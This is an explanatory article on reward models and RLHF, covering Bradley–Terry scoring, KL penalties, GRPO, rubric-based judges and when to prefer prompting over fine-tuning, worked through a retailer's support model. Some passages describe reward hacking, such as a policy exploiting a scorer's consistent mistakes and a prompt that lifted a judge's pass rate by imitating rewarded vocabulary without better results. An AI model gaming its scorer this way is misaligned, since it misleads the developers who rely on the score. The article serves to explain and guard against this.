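# Reward models that train a language model to an organisation's own standards

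## What a reward model is and how it changes a language model

A reward model takes a prompt and a reply and returns one number, a score that estimates how well people would like the reply compared with other replies to the same prompt. Developers use this score to train the language model that writes the replies, so that it writes high-scoring text more often. The approach belongs to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the family of methods behind ChatGPT and later assistants. Most published work aims for replies that people in general like, but an organisation can use the same method to train a model to its own standards.

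If a retailer answers customers with a language model and wants the replies to be accurate, brief and warm, that is its house standard. The written guidance its support staff already follow is called the company rules here, because researchers call the model being trained "the policy". The retailer would normally begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which means collecting good replies from its best agents and training the policy to imitate them. SFT doesn't evaluate what the policy then writes by itself, and much of that will be nearly right, such as a reply that is correct about the refund but curt, or charming but wrong. People could grade those replies, but not fast enough to keep up with training. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) scored two million outputs in each main training run, using at most 60,000 human labels. The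 retailer therefore needs a scorer, which is anything that automatically gives an output a number for use in training.

### Three kinds of scorer

The simplest scorer is code. A script counts the words in a reply, checks the refund amount against the order database and returns a number. Researchers call this a programmatic reward because nothing in it is learned. Mathematics training uses the simplest version. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), an answer that matches the reference earns 1 and any other answer earns 0. Code gives the same reply the same score every time. For the retailer, it can check brevity completely and accuracy in part, but it can measure warmth only crudely, for example by counting the word "sorry". Developers often add a rule of this kind to a less rigid scorer. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), for instance,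 penalises any response longer than 4,096 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), with a penalty that rises linearly to 0.5 at the 8,192-token limit.

A judge is a language model prompted to evaluate another model's output, usually with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that the judge marks as met or not met. Suppose a customer tells a retailer that a parcel shown as delivered on the tracking page has not arrived. The retailer's rubric might give 5 points for the correct next step, 2 for acknowledging the trouble, and −3 for promising a delivery date that the tracking data does not support. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the score is the total weight of the desirable criteria that the reply meets and the undesirable ones that it avoids, divided by the total weight of all the criteria, ignoring minus signs. A reply that gives the correct next step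 and promises no unsupported date, but does not acknowledge the trouble, scores (5 + 0 + 3) / 10 = 0.8.

A language model can write rubric items so that people don't have to write them all. For *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a model wrote 7 to 20 items per prompt, working from a reference answer. Marks can also be on a scale instead of yes or no. The judge in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) grades each criterion from 0 to 4, and the final reward combines that grade with separate rewards for format, citations and tool use. Anyone can read which criterion a reply failed, but no program can prove that the judge's mark is right. *Autorubric* (2026) explicitly contrasts this with code, which a program can check. In that paper's small training run, replies improved most on the criteria for style, phrasing and format but still failed some factual ones, which is the opposite of what a retailer that puts accuracy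 first would want.

A trained reward model works without written criteria. The retailer shows its support leads two replies to the same customer and asks which is better. Each answer makes a preference pair, and the retailer trains a model to predict the choices. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual design, in which a small final layer added to an existing language model turns its internal representation of the whole reply into a single number. Learning from choices suits qualities that people recognise more easily than they define, and warmth is surely one. The drawback is that the model gives a score, such as 1.7, without reasons. One variant, the principle-following reward model, reads its criteria as text when it scores a reply, so the retailer can change them without retraining.

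### From comparisons to a score

Asking the support leads to compare replies avoids two problems with asking them for marks out of ten. Ziegler and colleagues tried marks first, but two good raters would use the scale differently, and raters' marks drifted during training as they adjusted to the changing replies. A comparison such as "A is better than B" still has to be converted into a number for A and a number for B.

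The standard bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every reply a score r and sets the probability that a rater prefers A to B as the logistic function, written σ, of the difference:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give 50%. A difference of 1.0 gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%, and a difference of 2.0 gives about 88%. To fit the scores, the developer minimises a loss over all the preference pairs:

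loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

If the reward model scores the preferred reply 1.0 higher than the other, the loss for that pair is 0.31. If it scores the preferred reply 1.0 lower, the loss is 1.31, and the correction to the scores is about 2.7 times as large. Training therefore corrects the model most on the pairs it gets wrong.

The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, so a score has no meaning on its own and "at least 2.0" cannot serve as a pass mark. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) also proves that two reward functions predict exactly the same preferences if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. The retailer therefore cannot conclude from a score of 3.1 on a refund question and 1.4 on a password question that its model handles refunds better.

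The formula also assumes that each reply has one underlying strength. If the legal team wants caution and the marketing team wants charm, the fitted score will blend the two, in proportions that depend on how many pairs each team labelled. Lambert calls Bradley–Terry a useful approximation that often works well, which seems right.

### What training does with the score

With a scorer in hand, the developer trains the policy to raise its expected score without moving too far from where it started. In symbols, training maximises the average of

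r(x, y) − β · log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

Here x is a prompt from the training set, such as a customer's question, y is the policy's reply, and r(x, y) is the score the scorer gives that reply. π(y|x) is the probability of the reply under the current policy, and π_ref(y|x) is its probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, usually the model after SFT. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, and the whole subtracted term is the KL penalty. The coefficient β sets how much drift from the starting model lowers the score. If the policy has become 20 times more likely than the starting model to write a reply, the logarithm is about 3, and with β at 0.1 the reply loses 0.3 from its score.

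A penalty holds the policy back because the score measures what the company wants only roughly, and only on the kind of text the scorer was built for. Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy within the range where their reward model was valid, and to preserve variety. Their style raters judged only style, so the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic. When they removed it in a test with an automatic sentiment scorer, the policy wrote strings such as "easily easily easily".

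This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues take as their starting point. The ideal policy gives each reply its probability under the starting model multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. With β at 0.5, a reply that scores 1.0 higher than another becomes about 7 times more likely relative to it than before. With β at 0.1 the factor is about 22,000, which is close to relying on the score alone. Real training runs stop short of this ideal, but the formula shows that training works by making some of the replies the starting model could already have written far more common.

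Developers disagree about how large the penalty should be. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) set β to 0.04, and *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) set it to 0.1, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* switched the penalty off. Lambert reports that many training setups for reasoning also switch it off. Code can often check the answer to a reasoning task directly, which probably weakens the case for a penalty. A retailer that uses a learned score for warmth has less reason to drop it.

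### One training step, with four replies

The objective defines what to maximise but not how to adjust the model. *DeepSeekMath*, a paper from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, introduced a method that is now common, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the policy writes a group of replies and the scorer scores each one. A reply's "advantage" is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Here is one step for the missing parcel, with the rubric above and four replies.

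| Reply | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage | Push |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: correct next step, kind, no invented date | 1.0 | +0.3 | +1.18 | strongly up |
| B: correct next step, cold, no invented date | 0.8 | +0.1 | +0.39 | slightly up |
| C: correct next step, kind, invents a date | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | none |
| D: wrong next step, cold, no invented date | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.57 | strongly down |

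The mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation about 0.25. The update then raises the probability of every token in replies A and B and lowers that of every token in reply D, in proportion to the advantage. GRPO doesn't identify which sentences in A raised its score, so the kind opening and the order number get the same advantage. A clipping rule limits the step by no longer raising a token's probability from this batch once the token is about 20% more likely than when the policy wrote the reply. The KL penalty is a separate term.

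GRPO rewards a reply for scoring above its group's average, so it can reinforce a bad reply if the others are worse. Reply C promises a date that nobody can keep, but it isn't penalised because its score equals the average. In a weaker group, the same score would have been above average, and GRPO would have reinforced the reply, including the invented date.

If all four replies score the same, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. This happens easily when the scorer gives only a pass or a fail, and *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* includes a pass-or-fail run to demonstrate the problem. Dividing by the standard deviation causes the opposite problem, because it can magnify tiny differences. Scores of 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.69 produce advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so a gap of one hundredth,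 which may be only noise in the judge, affects training as much as a real difference in quality. Lambert describes a variant that skips the division. In practice, groups are larger than four. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 replies per question, and *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* sampled 8.

GRPO has older and simpler alternatives. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) raises and lowers the probability of replies in much the same way, but it compares each score with the prediction of an additional trained network, typically about as large as the policy. Best-of-n selection leaves the policy unchanged. The policy writes n replies, the scorer ranks them, and the customer sees the top one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate scorer and trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, using the Bradley–Terry loss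 with β · log(π/π_ref) in place of the score.

### The first systems, and how far raters agreed

Researchers had used human comparisons to train agents in simple simulated environments before anyone tried the method on large language models. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to GPT-2, an early text generator. Raters saw four continuations of a passage and picked the best. For style, 5,000 such choices were enough. Raters preferred the model's text after this training to its text before in 88% of cases for cheerfulness and 86% for vivid description. Summarisation took 60,000 choices, and the resulting model mostly copied whole sentences from the source.

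Raters often disagreed. When two raters saw the same four options, they picked the same one 38% of the time when judging cheerfulness and 46% of the time when judging summaries of Reddit posts, compared with 25% by chance. Two of the researchers, who had designed the tasks, agreed 62% of the time on cheerfulness and 61% on summaries. A company can expect similar disagreement when it asks two of its own managers which reply sounds more like the company.

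OpenAI's InstructGPT established the training sequence that later projects copied. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how about 40 contractors first wrote example replies for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then ranked four to nine outputs per prompt, on some 33,000 prompts, to train the reward model. OpenAI then used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. In 85% of comparisons, contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of the original GPT-3, which was the same size.

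The contractors who supplied the training data agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. A separate group, who labelled no training data, agreed on 77.3%. The reward model correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by the contractors it had learned from and 69.6% of choices by contractors left out of its training. Random guessing would score 50%, so these figures are not directly comparable with those from 2019, which were based on four-way choices.

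So the reward model matched a contractor's choice about as often as another contractor would have. That is respectable, but there may have been room for improvement. By a rough calculation, if every pair had been equally contentious, a predictor that always sided with the majority would have reached about 84%. If the contractors had instead been unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, no predictor could have beaten 73%. The best achievable accuracy was somewhere between these figures, but the published averages are not enough to work out where. They also don't show whether the reward model's mistakes were scattered or all of one kind. This matters a good deal for training because a policy can learn to exploit a consistent mistake (reward hacking), whereas scattered mistakes tend to cancel out.

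### Human work before training and human work after

The two OpenAI projects collected human labels at different stages. Ziegler and colleagues tested two schedules. In one, raters labelled only text from the original model, before the policy's training began. In the other, raters kept labelling the policy's newest outputs, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times. The continued labelling helped with summaries but made no visible difference for style. InstructGPT was closer to the first schedule. Most of its comparisons used outputs from models trained only with SFT, and the 31,000 prompts for the PPO stage had no human labels, although the team could repeat the cycle with new comparisons.

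The retailer's work before training includes writing the rubric and choosing its weights, or labelling preference pairs, and then testing whether the scorer agrees with the support leads. Automation can shift this work but doesn't really eliminate it. For example, the machine-written criteria in *Rubrics as Rewards* relied on existing reference answers for each question as a substitute for expert judgement.

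People's remaining work is to check and correct the scorer. During training, they can compare the policy's latest replies and use the results to update the scorer. They can also grade a sample by hand and use this more trusted reference score to check the proxy score, which is the score that training pushes up. After release, they can read live conversations and complaints and correct the scorer's mistakes.

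"Without ongoing human feedback" means only that this continuing work stops. The scorer still reflects all the human judgements used to build it, but it is frozen, meaning that nobody updates it with new ones. If the retailer shortens its refund window in March, a scorer frozen in January will keep rewarding replies that quote the old window.

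## Deciding whether to train against a scorer at all

Suppose the retailer collects 5,000 customer questions, has the policy write 8 replies to each, and goes through the whole set twice. That makes 80,000 replies to score. At three minutes a reply, the support leads would need 4,000 hours, about two years of full-time work for one person. They also couldn't score the replies in advance, because the policy keeps changing and writes its next replies only after the last ones have scores.

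A judge is much cheaper. If a support lead's time costs $40 an hour, the 4,000 hours of scoring by hand cost $160,000. If a judge reads 2,500 tokens per reply (the rubric, the conversation and the reply itself) and writes 200, at $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written, it costs $280. All these prices are assumptions, but the judge would still be far cheaper than people if it cost a hundred times more. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* documentation describes a managed service that pauses any job once training and grading together have cost $5,000, which is $1.25 for each hour of scoring by hand.

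This is a strong argument for automatic scoring once a company has decided on reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show that the company should use reinforcement learning. The retailer might get the replies it wants from a better prompt, which takes far fewer scores to find. People also still have to check the judge. If two support leads each grade the same 500 replies, they spend 50 hours before training begins, and some review has to continue afterwards.

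### Five options, from least effort to most

The retailer can start by putting its style guide in the prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every customer message. This helps when the model could write in the house style but hasn't been given the rules. The retailer can also change a rule in a minute by editing the prompt.

Retrieval looks up relevant documents, such as the current refund policy, and adds them to the prompt. This helps when facts are missing or changing, but it doesn't fix a curt tone. It is also limited when the model has never learned to use the knowledge it is given. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) describes C3 AI, a business-software company whose in-house type system does not appear in public training data. Retrieval alone produced an 11% pass rate on the company's coding test. Agents and tools raised that to about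 60%, but each response took roughly two minutes.

SFT is the first option that changes the model's weights. It suits a standard that good examples convey better than a description does. Preference training, usually DPO, adds examples that narrowly fail the standard, so the model also learns what to avoid. For example, *Supplement Generation Training for Enhancing Agentic Task Performance* (2026) trained a helper model to write extra guidance for a frozen model. SFT of the helper improved results by 5% over the frozen model alone, and five rounds of DPO brought the gain to 21%. Two prompt optimisers, TextGrad and DSPy, achieved only marginal gains.

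Reinforcement learning takes the most work, because the scorer has to grade whatever the policy writes. In return, the policy learns from its current mistakes instead of from a fixed set of examples. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compared GRPO with fine-tuning on the model's own successful outputs, using the same prompts and the same automatic checker. GRPO scored 8.4 to 10.9 percentage points higher, and three rounds of fine-tuning closed only about 30% of the largest gap. The test used one artificial counting task and one small model, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other settings. *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026), however, found that training a planning model with GRPO led to a lower success rate (18%) than training it with DPO (21%).

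Best-of-n selection uses the scorer to pick the best of several replies, without training the model. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) recommends selection when the model already writes good replies often enough and the scorer can reliably identify them. The retailer would pay to generate the extra replies for every customer message.

### Prompt optimisation against reinforcement learning

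A company can also improve the prompt automatically. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compares a method for doing this with GRPO. The method, also called GEPA, runs the current prompt on a few examples and collects a score and written feedback for each, such as which criteria the output failed. A language model reads the outputs and feedback and rewrites the prompt. If the new version does better on those examples, GEPA keeps it and tests it on a larger validation set. It picks the next prompt to revise from those with the top score on at least one validation example, so that an unusual but useful approach can be developed further. At the end, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average validation score.

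The comparison used Qwen3 8B, a small open model. GRPO had 24,000 rollouts for each task, a rollout being one scored attempt.

| Task | Untuned | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (fact verification) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
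| PUPA (privacy-aware delegation) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 (competition maths) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA raised the average by 9.6 points and GRPO by 3.7, but nearly all of that lead comes from HotpotQA and HoVer, which require searching for documents in several steps. On the other four tasks, GEPA's average lead is under one point and it does clearly worse on AIME, though it used only 8% to 15% as many rollouts on those four. GEPA also received written feedback, while GRPO received only a number. As Wahi points out, a richer critique may help whether a developer is changing prompts or weights.

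Later results are mixed too. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) found that GEPA raised accuracy on a set of maths problems from 85.2% to 90.8%, while a hand-written prompt gained a statistically insignificant 2 points. But in *p1* (2026), GEPA barely improved on the base model across a varied set of reasoning problems. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026), whose lead authors include GEPA's first author, concludes that prompts alone usually can't match the gains from training weights. The researchers alternated between optimising prompts and training weights. On a hard version of HoVer, the new prompts alone reached 10.6%, the trained weights alone 11.6%, and both together 21.2%. On maths, almost all of the gain came from the weights.

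None of these tasks measures tone. IFBench and PUPA are probably the closest, and GEPA beat GRPO on both. This is weak evidence, but it is a reason to try optimising the prompt before training the model.

With prompt optimisation, people could also do some of the grading themselves. GEPA spent most of its rollouts on choosing between candidate prompts and learned from only 79 to 737 per task. At three minutes each, people could grade those in 4 to 37 hours, and GEPA can use their written explanations. Choosing between the candidates would still take hundreds or thousands more scores. The retailer could instead collect pairwise preferences, which *PrefPO* (2026) uses to improve prompts. That method had the highest average over nine tasks in a comparison that included GEPA.

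Unlike trained weights, a prompt can also remain useful after a switch to a different model. Agrawal and colleagues optimised prompts on Qwen3 8B, and the same prompts, unchanged, raised the scores of GPT-4.1 Mini, a model from another company, by an average of 9 points.

Tuning a prompt against a judge still carries a risk of reward hacking. Wahi reports a production system in which one revised prompt raised the judge's pass rate for written rationales from 23.1% to 80.0% by imitating vocabulary the judge rewarded. The system became no more precise at identifying defects.

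### What has to be true before reinforcement learning can work

OpenAI sold a managed version of this training as reinforcement fine-tuning, and its advice on when to use it also applies to other platforms. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide, the model must already succeed at the task some of the time. This follows from how GRPO works. With a pass-or-fail scorer and eight replies per prompt, a model that succeeds 10% of the time produces a mix of passes and failures on about 57% of prompts, and it learns only from those prompts. At a 1% success rate the figure is 8%, and at 0% or 100% it is zero, so the model learns nothing.

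Tone meets this condition easily, because current models can write a brief, warm reply at least occasionally. The retailer is more likely to find that a good prompt already produces the right tone in nearly every reply, which leaves little for training to improve.

The guide also asks for qualified people to reach the same answer when they work separately from the same instructions. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* says that if two careful people often disagree, the task is too fuzzy, and the developer should rewrite it or split it up. The frequent disagreements among Ziegler and colleagues' raters suggest that tone meets this requirement least well. Values vary more in how well they meet it. "Never promise a delivery date that the tracking data does not support" is almost a factual matter, but "Treat the customer fairly" leaves room for disagreement, since one support lead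 might refund a late return that another would refuse.

When two leads disagree about whether a reply is warm, it helps to split the question into narrower ones. They may well agree on whether the reply acknowledges the customer's problem before quoting the policy. But the narrower question may leave out whatever made them disagree, and the model would then learn only the narrow behaviour.

Finally, a grader must be able to score every output without a person. OpenAI accepts language-model judges for this, so tone and values formally qualify, but a judge will always return a score, even a wrong one. OpenAI advises testing that the judge's grades are stable and match people's preferences. It also recommends using graduated scores rather than pass or fail, choosing tasks that a model can't succeed at by guessing, and starting with a trial of between several dozen and a few hundred examples.

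OpenAI lists style and safety among the goals that training against a scorer can serve, but its published use cases are writing working code, extracting facts and applying complex rules. Examples include medical coding and tax analysis. Experts can look up the answers to these tasks or settle them by discussion, but are less able to do so when judging whether a response is warm.

### What a company can still buy in late 2026

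OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service in stages, according to its *Deprecations* page. On 7 May 2026, it closed the service to organisations that had never used it. From 2 July, it also excluded those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027. Customers' existing fine-tuned models will run only as long as OpenAI supports their base model, which may not be long. OpenAI has scheduled the shutdown of o4-mini, the only model it offered for reinforcement fine-tuning, for 23 October 2026.

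OpenAI told developers in an email that newer models follow instructions and formats much better, and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster" (quoted in Sawers, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*).

Other companies still sell managed training. Sawers names Google's service for Gemini and Amazon's for Claude. Microsoft lists reinforcement fine-tuning for o4-mini and, in private preview, for GPT-5. Organisations can also download open-weight models and train them on rented or owned machines. A provider's shutdown dates then don't affect them, but they have to do the engineering themselves. Gradient Flow's *Specialized AI Is Getting Easier to Build*, a newsletter piece from July 2026, counts more than 25 startups that build tools for reinforcement fine-tuning.

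Several companies have gone further and run their own training programmes. Lorica's examples include Cursor, which trains a coding model inside environments that resemble its product, and Reddit, which used Amazon's managed infrastructure to build a moderation model. C3 AI has repeated its training process over five generations as better open models appeared. T-Tech's customer-support agent, described in a later section, is closer to the retailer's case.

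### Thomson Reuters: what a full programme costs

An organisation that budgets only for the final training run will badly underestimate the cost of training its own model. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) gives unusually detailed figures for one such project, in which the legal database and news company Thomson Reuters turned Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight Chinese model, into a model for legal, tax and news work. The technical team never exceeded three dozen people and had at most 368 of Nvidia's B200 chips at any time. The final training run took three weeks and cost under $450,000 in computing. The whole project cost about $40 million, including staff, expert labour, vendors and earlier experiments, so the final run accounted for roughly 1% of the total.

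Joel Hron, the company's chief technology officer, told Lorica that it began with a lighter approach, using commercial models and LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. The models improved at the target tasks but got worse at others. This matters to the retailer because light fine-tuning is what a company with a modest budget would try. A model trained to sound warmer could become worse at reading an order history, and a test of warmth wouldn't reveal the decline.

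For the later model, the team mixed in data to rehearse old skills and tested a broad range of abilities throughout training. The model's average score on the final benchmarks was 78.5, up from 73.0 for the base model, but its coding score fell from 43.9 to 39.9. The team also used a written constitution to set the model's values. Its political neutrality score rose from 51.5 to 97.3, while a robustness score fell from 66.7 to 60.3. A company can apparently train values into a model, though this takes far more effort than a style guide.

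It is harder to tell how much better the result is for customers. Experts preferred the Thomson system to five rival systems in a blind study of more than 3,000 conversations, but Thomson could search licensed legal and news databases while the rivals had only the web. SiliconANGLE's *Thomson Reuters launches proprietary AI model for legal work* (2026) reports that in tests where every model had the same access, Thomson was broadly competitive on the web alone and equal or slightly better with the company's own content. Much of the advantage in the blind study therefore probably came from the databases.

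The model handles about 5% to 10% of the AI workload in CoCounsel, the company's legal assistant, according to Lorica. Most of that share is high-volume document review, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still handle much of the remaining workload. The work also continues after the first model is trained. LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Launches Thomson, Its Own Proprietary LLM* (2026) reports that Hron told reporters the company had replaced the open model it starts from close to half a dozen times.

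### Two readings of the same evidence

One reading of the evidence is that most organisations should rely on prompts. OpenAI's customers were evidently finding fewer reasons to fine-tune, and Thomson Reuters needed $40 million and years of specialist work for a model that handles a minority of its traffic. Sawers quotes similar remarks from Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells monitoring tools for AI systems. Voss said that a few companies with dedicated teams train more than ever, while everyone else improves the prompts, tools and tests around a model. Some of these sources have a commercial interest in prompting, since OpenAI sells the models that people prompt and Sawers writes for Tessl, which sells tools for managing what goes into prompts.

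Companies that use language models heavily for repetitive tasks may instead gain from training. The newsletter Gradient Flow reports that they turn to it because each prompt fix breaks something else, running costs rise, and providers change or retire the models they depend on. It also reports gains of 10 to 30 percentage points from specialised models on well-defined tasks, though these are examples that people described to the newsletter, not controlled comparisons.

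The number of replies a model writes explains much of the disagreement. Suppose the retailer's style guide is 3,000 tokens long and the model reads it with every message, at the same assumed price of $1 per million tokens. At a million replies a month, the guide costs $3,000 a month. If training made the guide unnecessary, and the trained model cost no more to run, a $5,000 training job would pay for itself in under two months. At 10,000 replies a month, the guide costs $30 a month and the same job would take about 14 years to pay for itself, long after the base model had been retired.

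For tone and values, a careful prompt looks like a better default than training. The best evidence for training concerns specialised knowledge and tasks with checkable answers, which don't include a retailer's tone. The case for training is stronger when revising the prompt no longer improves the results, when volume is high, or when the company has to run the model on its own machines.

### A decision procedure

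1. Put the style guide in the prompt, and have two support leads separately grade a few hundred replies. If they often disagree, rewrite the standard before doing anything else.
2. Sort the failures. Use retrieval for wrong or outdated facts, and revise the prompt, by hand or with an optimiser, for poor manner. Have people grade the results on questions that played no part in the revision.
3. If failures remain and the volume justifies the cost, try SFT on good replies and then preference pairs. Test the model's other abilities before and after.
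4. Move to reinforcement learning only if those methods have stalled, the model sometimes succeeds, and a judge agrees with the support leads about as well as they agree with each other. Start with a few hundred prompts.
5. Keep the graded replies, the examples and the tests. The retailer will need them again when it changes its base model.

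## Writing standards as rules and rubrics that can be scored

The retailer's style guide asks for replies that are "helpful, accurate and warm". Support leads can apply this because they know the refund rules and have read thousands of replies, but a judge given only those words may reward the wrong reply. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) describes a fluent answer that invents a 60-day return window when the policy allows 30 days for electronics. A judge scoring text for being helpful, factual and clear may well score it highly. The retailer therefore has to rewrite its standard as criteria that a judge or a short program can apply without already knowing what the company meant.

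### Turning documents and past replies into criteria

Company rules are the easiest place to start because many of them are nearly scoring criteria already. The rubric-generating prompt in *OpenRubrics* (2025) separates "hard rules", which come from explicit requirements, from "principles", which come from comparing better and worse answers. The retailer can sort its own standards the same way. For example, a required refund notice is a hard rule, while "Be warm" is a principle that someone has to translate into features a reader can find in a reply.

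| Source | Criterion | Checked by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Style guide: "be brief" | The reply has no more than 120 words | Code |
| Company rules | The reply contains the standard refund notice, word for word | Code |
| Style guide: "be warm" | The reply acknowledges the customer's specific problem before it quotes a rule | Judge |
| Style guide: "be honest" | If the tracking data does not show where the parcel is, the reply admits this | Judge with the tracking data |
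| Company values: "be fair" | The reply mentions every remedy that the rules allow in this case | Judge with the rules and order record |
| Past complaints | The reply promises something that the rules forbid (negative points) | Judge with the rules |

Much of what support leads look for isn't in any document, but it may be in their comments on colleagues' drafts. In *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026) had a language model infer a rubric from reviewers' comments on particular passages. A model then used the rubric to predict the comments on other passages and revised the criteria that led to wrong predictions. Each criterion covers when it applies, what concern to raise, how it differs from similar criteria, and examples. The retailer's criterion for warmth might apply only when a customer reports a problem, exclude general apologies, and quote one good opening and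 one poor one.

The average match between predicted and actual comments, scored from 0 to 10, rose from 2.9 without a rubric to 4.9 with the refined one. Most of that gain came from tasks where the researchers had constructed the comments from existing rubrics. On the two tasks with comments from real reviews, the score rose only from 3.0 to 3.4 and from 8.0 to 8.7. Old comments can probably supply a first draft of the rubric, but the support leads will have to correct it.

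Criteria can also come from preference pairs. Roy and colleagues have a model list 5 to 15 differences between the two replies in each pair, then merge thousands of these differences into about 20 criteria. Some differences are common but don't show which reply is better. For example, many pairs may differ in length even though the longer reply wins only half the time. Dropping such criteria raised the judges' accuracy at picking the preferred reply from 65.0% to 68.6%.

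### Wording a criterion so that two people agree

Roy and colleagues check that each criterion has five properties: it measures one behaviour, doesn't contradict itself, can be answered from the material the judge is given, describes concretely what earns a high or low score, and makes clear when it applies. "The reply is warm and accurate" fails the first check because it combines two behaviours, which leaves a judge no correct way to score a warm reply with the wrong deadline. It can be split into one criterion for getting the deadline right and another for acknowledging the problem.

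Each part should then have a yes-or-no answer. The prompt in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) requires a clear boundary between pass and fail, and rules out vague words such as "good" and "nice". Several yes-or-no answers with different weights add up to a graduated score, so this is consistent with OpenAI's advice to prefer graduated scores. OpenAI also recommends putting examples of great, fair and poor answers in the judge's prompt.

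A precise criterion can still be wrong for the company. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) has a criterion for positive language that favours words such as "opportunity" and penalises "problem", "risk" and "failure". If the retailer copied it, a reply that acknowledged the customer's problem would lose points.

Two support leads should therefore mark the same replies separately, criterion by criterion, and they may differ more often than they expect. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) reports agreement between people marking students' written answers. Agreement was at least tentatively acceptable on only 5 of 31 criteria in economics and 32 of 72 in medicine. The raters agreed more on an overall score. Perhaps their disagreements on single criteria partly cancelled out in the total, or perhaps they shared an impression of quality that the criteria did not cover. The second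 explanation would be worse for the retailer, because a judge that marks only the criteria would miss that quality too.

A simple agreement percentage can also hide disagreement about rare failures. Suppose each lead marks 5% of replies as containing a forbidden promise. Even if they chose those replies at random, they would agree on about 90% of replies. The test set therefore needs plenty of replies that break the rule.

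### Criteria for what must not appear

Expert rubrics often include criteria for what an answer should avoid. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI answers to medical questions, used 41,180 criteria written by physicians, of which 12,218 (30%) describe content to avoid.

Such criteria are easy to get backwards. *Rubrics as Rewards* gives two example rubrics, each with a "pitfall" item worth −1. In a medical example, the item reads "Does not mention the risks" of correcting the patient's blood chemistry too quickly, so a "yes" means the answer is bad. In a chemistry example, the item begins "The answer must not incorrectly assume", so a judge could reasonably mark a good answer as meeting it, and the answer would lose a point. For training, the researchers worded pitfalls positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", and gave them positive weights. The retailer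 can use either form but should use the same one throughout.

Judges may also give the same verdict when a criterion is reversed. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of each criterion while keeping the conversation and response the same. The verdict should have flipped every time, but it flipped in only 16.8% of pairs with Gemma and 32.2% with LLaMA (two families of open models). A small model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been imperfect, though the researchers checked them by hand. A simple test for the retailer is to give the judge each criterion in both forms and look for verdicts that don't change.

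### Why people revise their criteria as they read outputs

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found in *Who Validates the Validators?* that people don't settle a rubric before they start grading replies. Nine professionals who build products with language models used a tool called EvalGen to write checks for a model's outputs. For most of them, the model's task was to extract named entities, such as people and companies, from 100 tweets. The tool suggested criteria, had the user mark outputs as good or bad, and chose the checks that best matched those marks.

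As the participants read more outputs, they changed their minds about what they wanted, which the researchers called "criteria drift". One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Some wanted to add criteria after seeing a kind of failure they hadn't imagined. Others reinterpreted the criteria they already had. Two participants at first failed any output that listed something other than a proper noun, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most of the listed entities were proper nouns.

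That change could mean the participants had discovered their real standard, or that they lowered it to what the model could manage. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. Nine people and one main task are also a small basis for the paper's claim that nobody can fully determine criteria before judging outputs.

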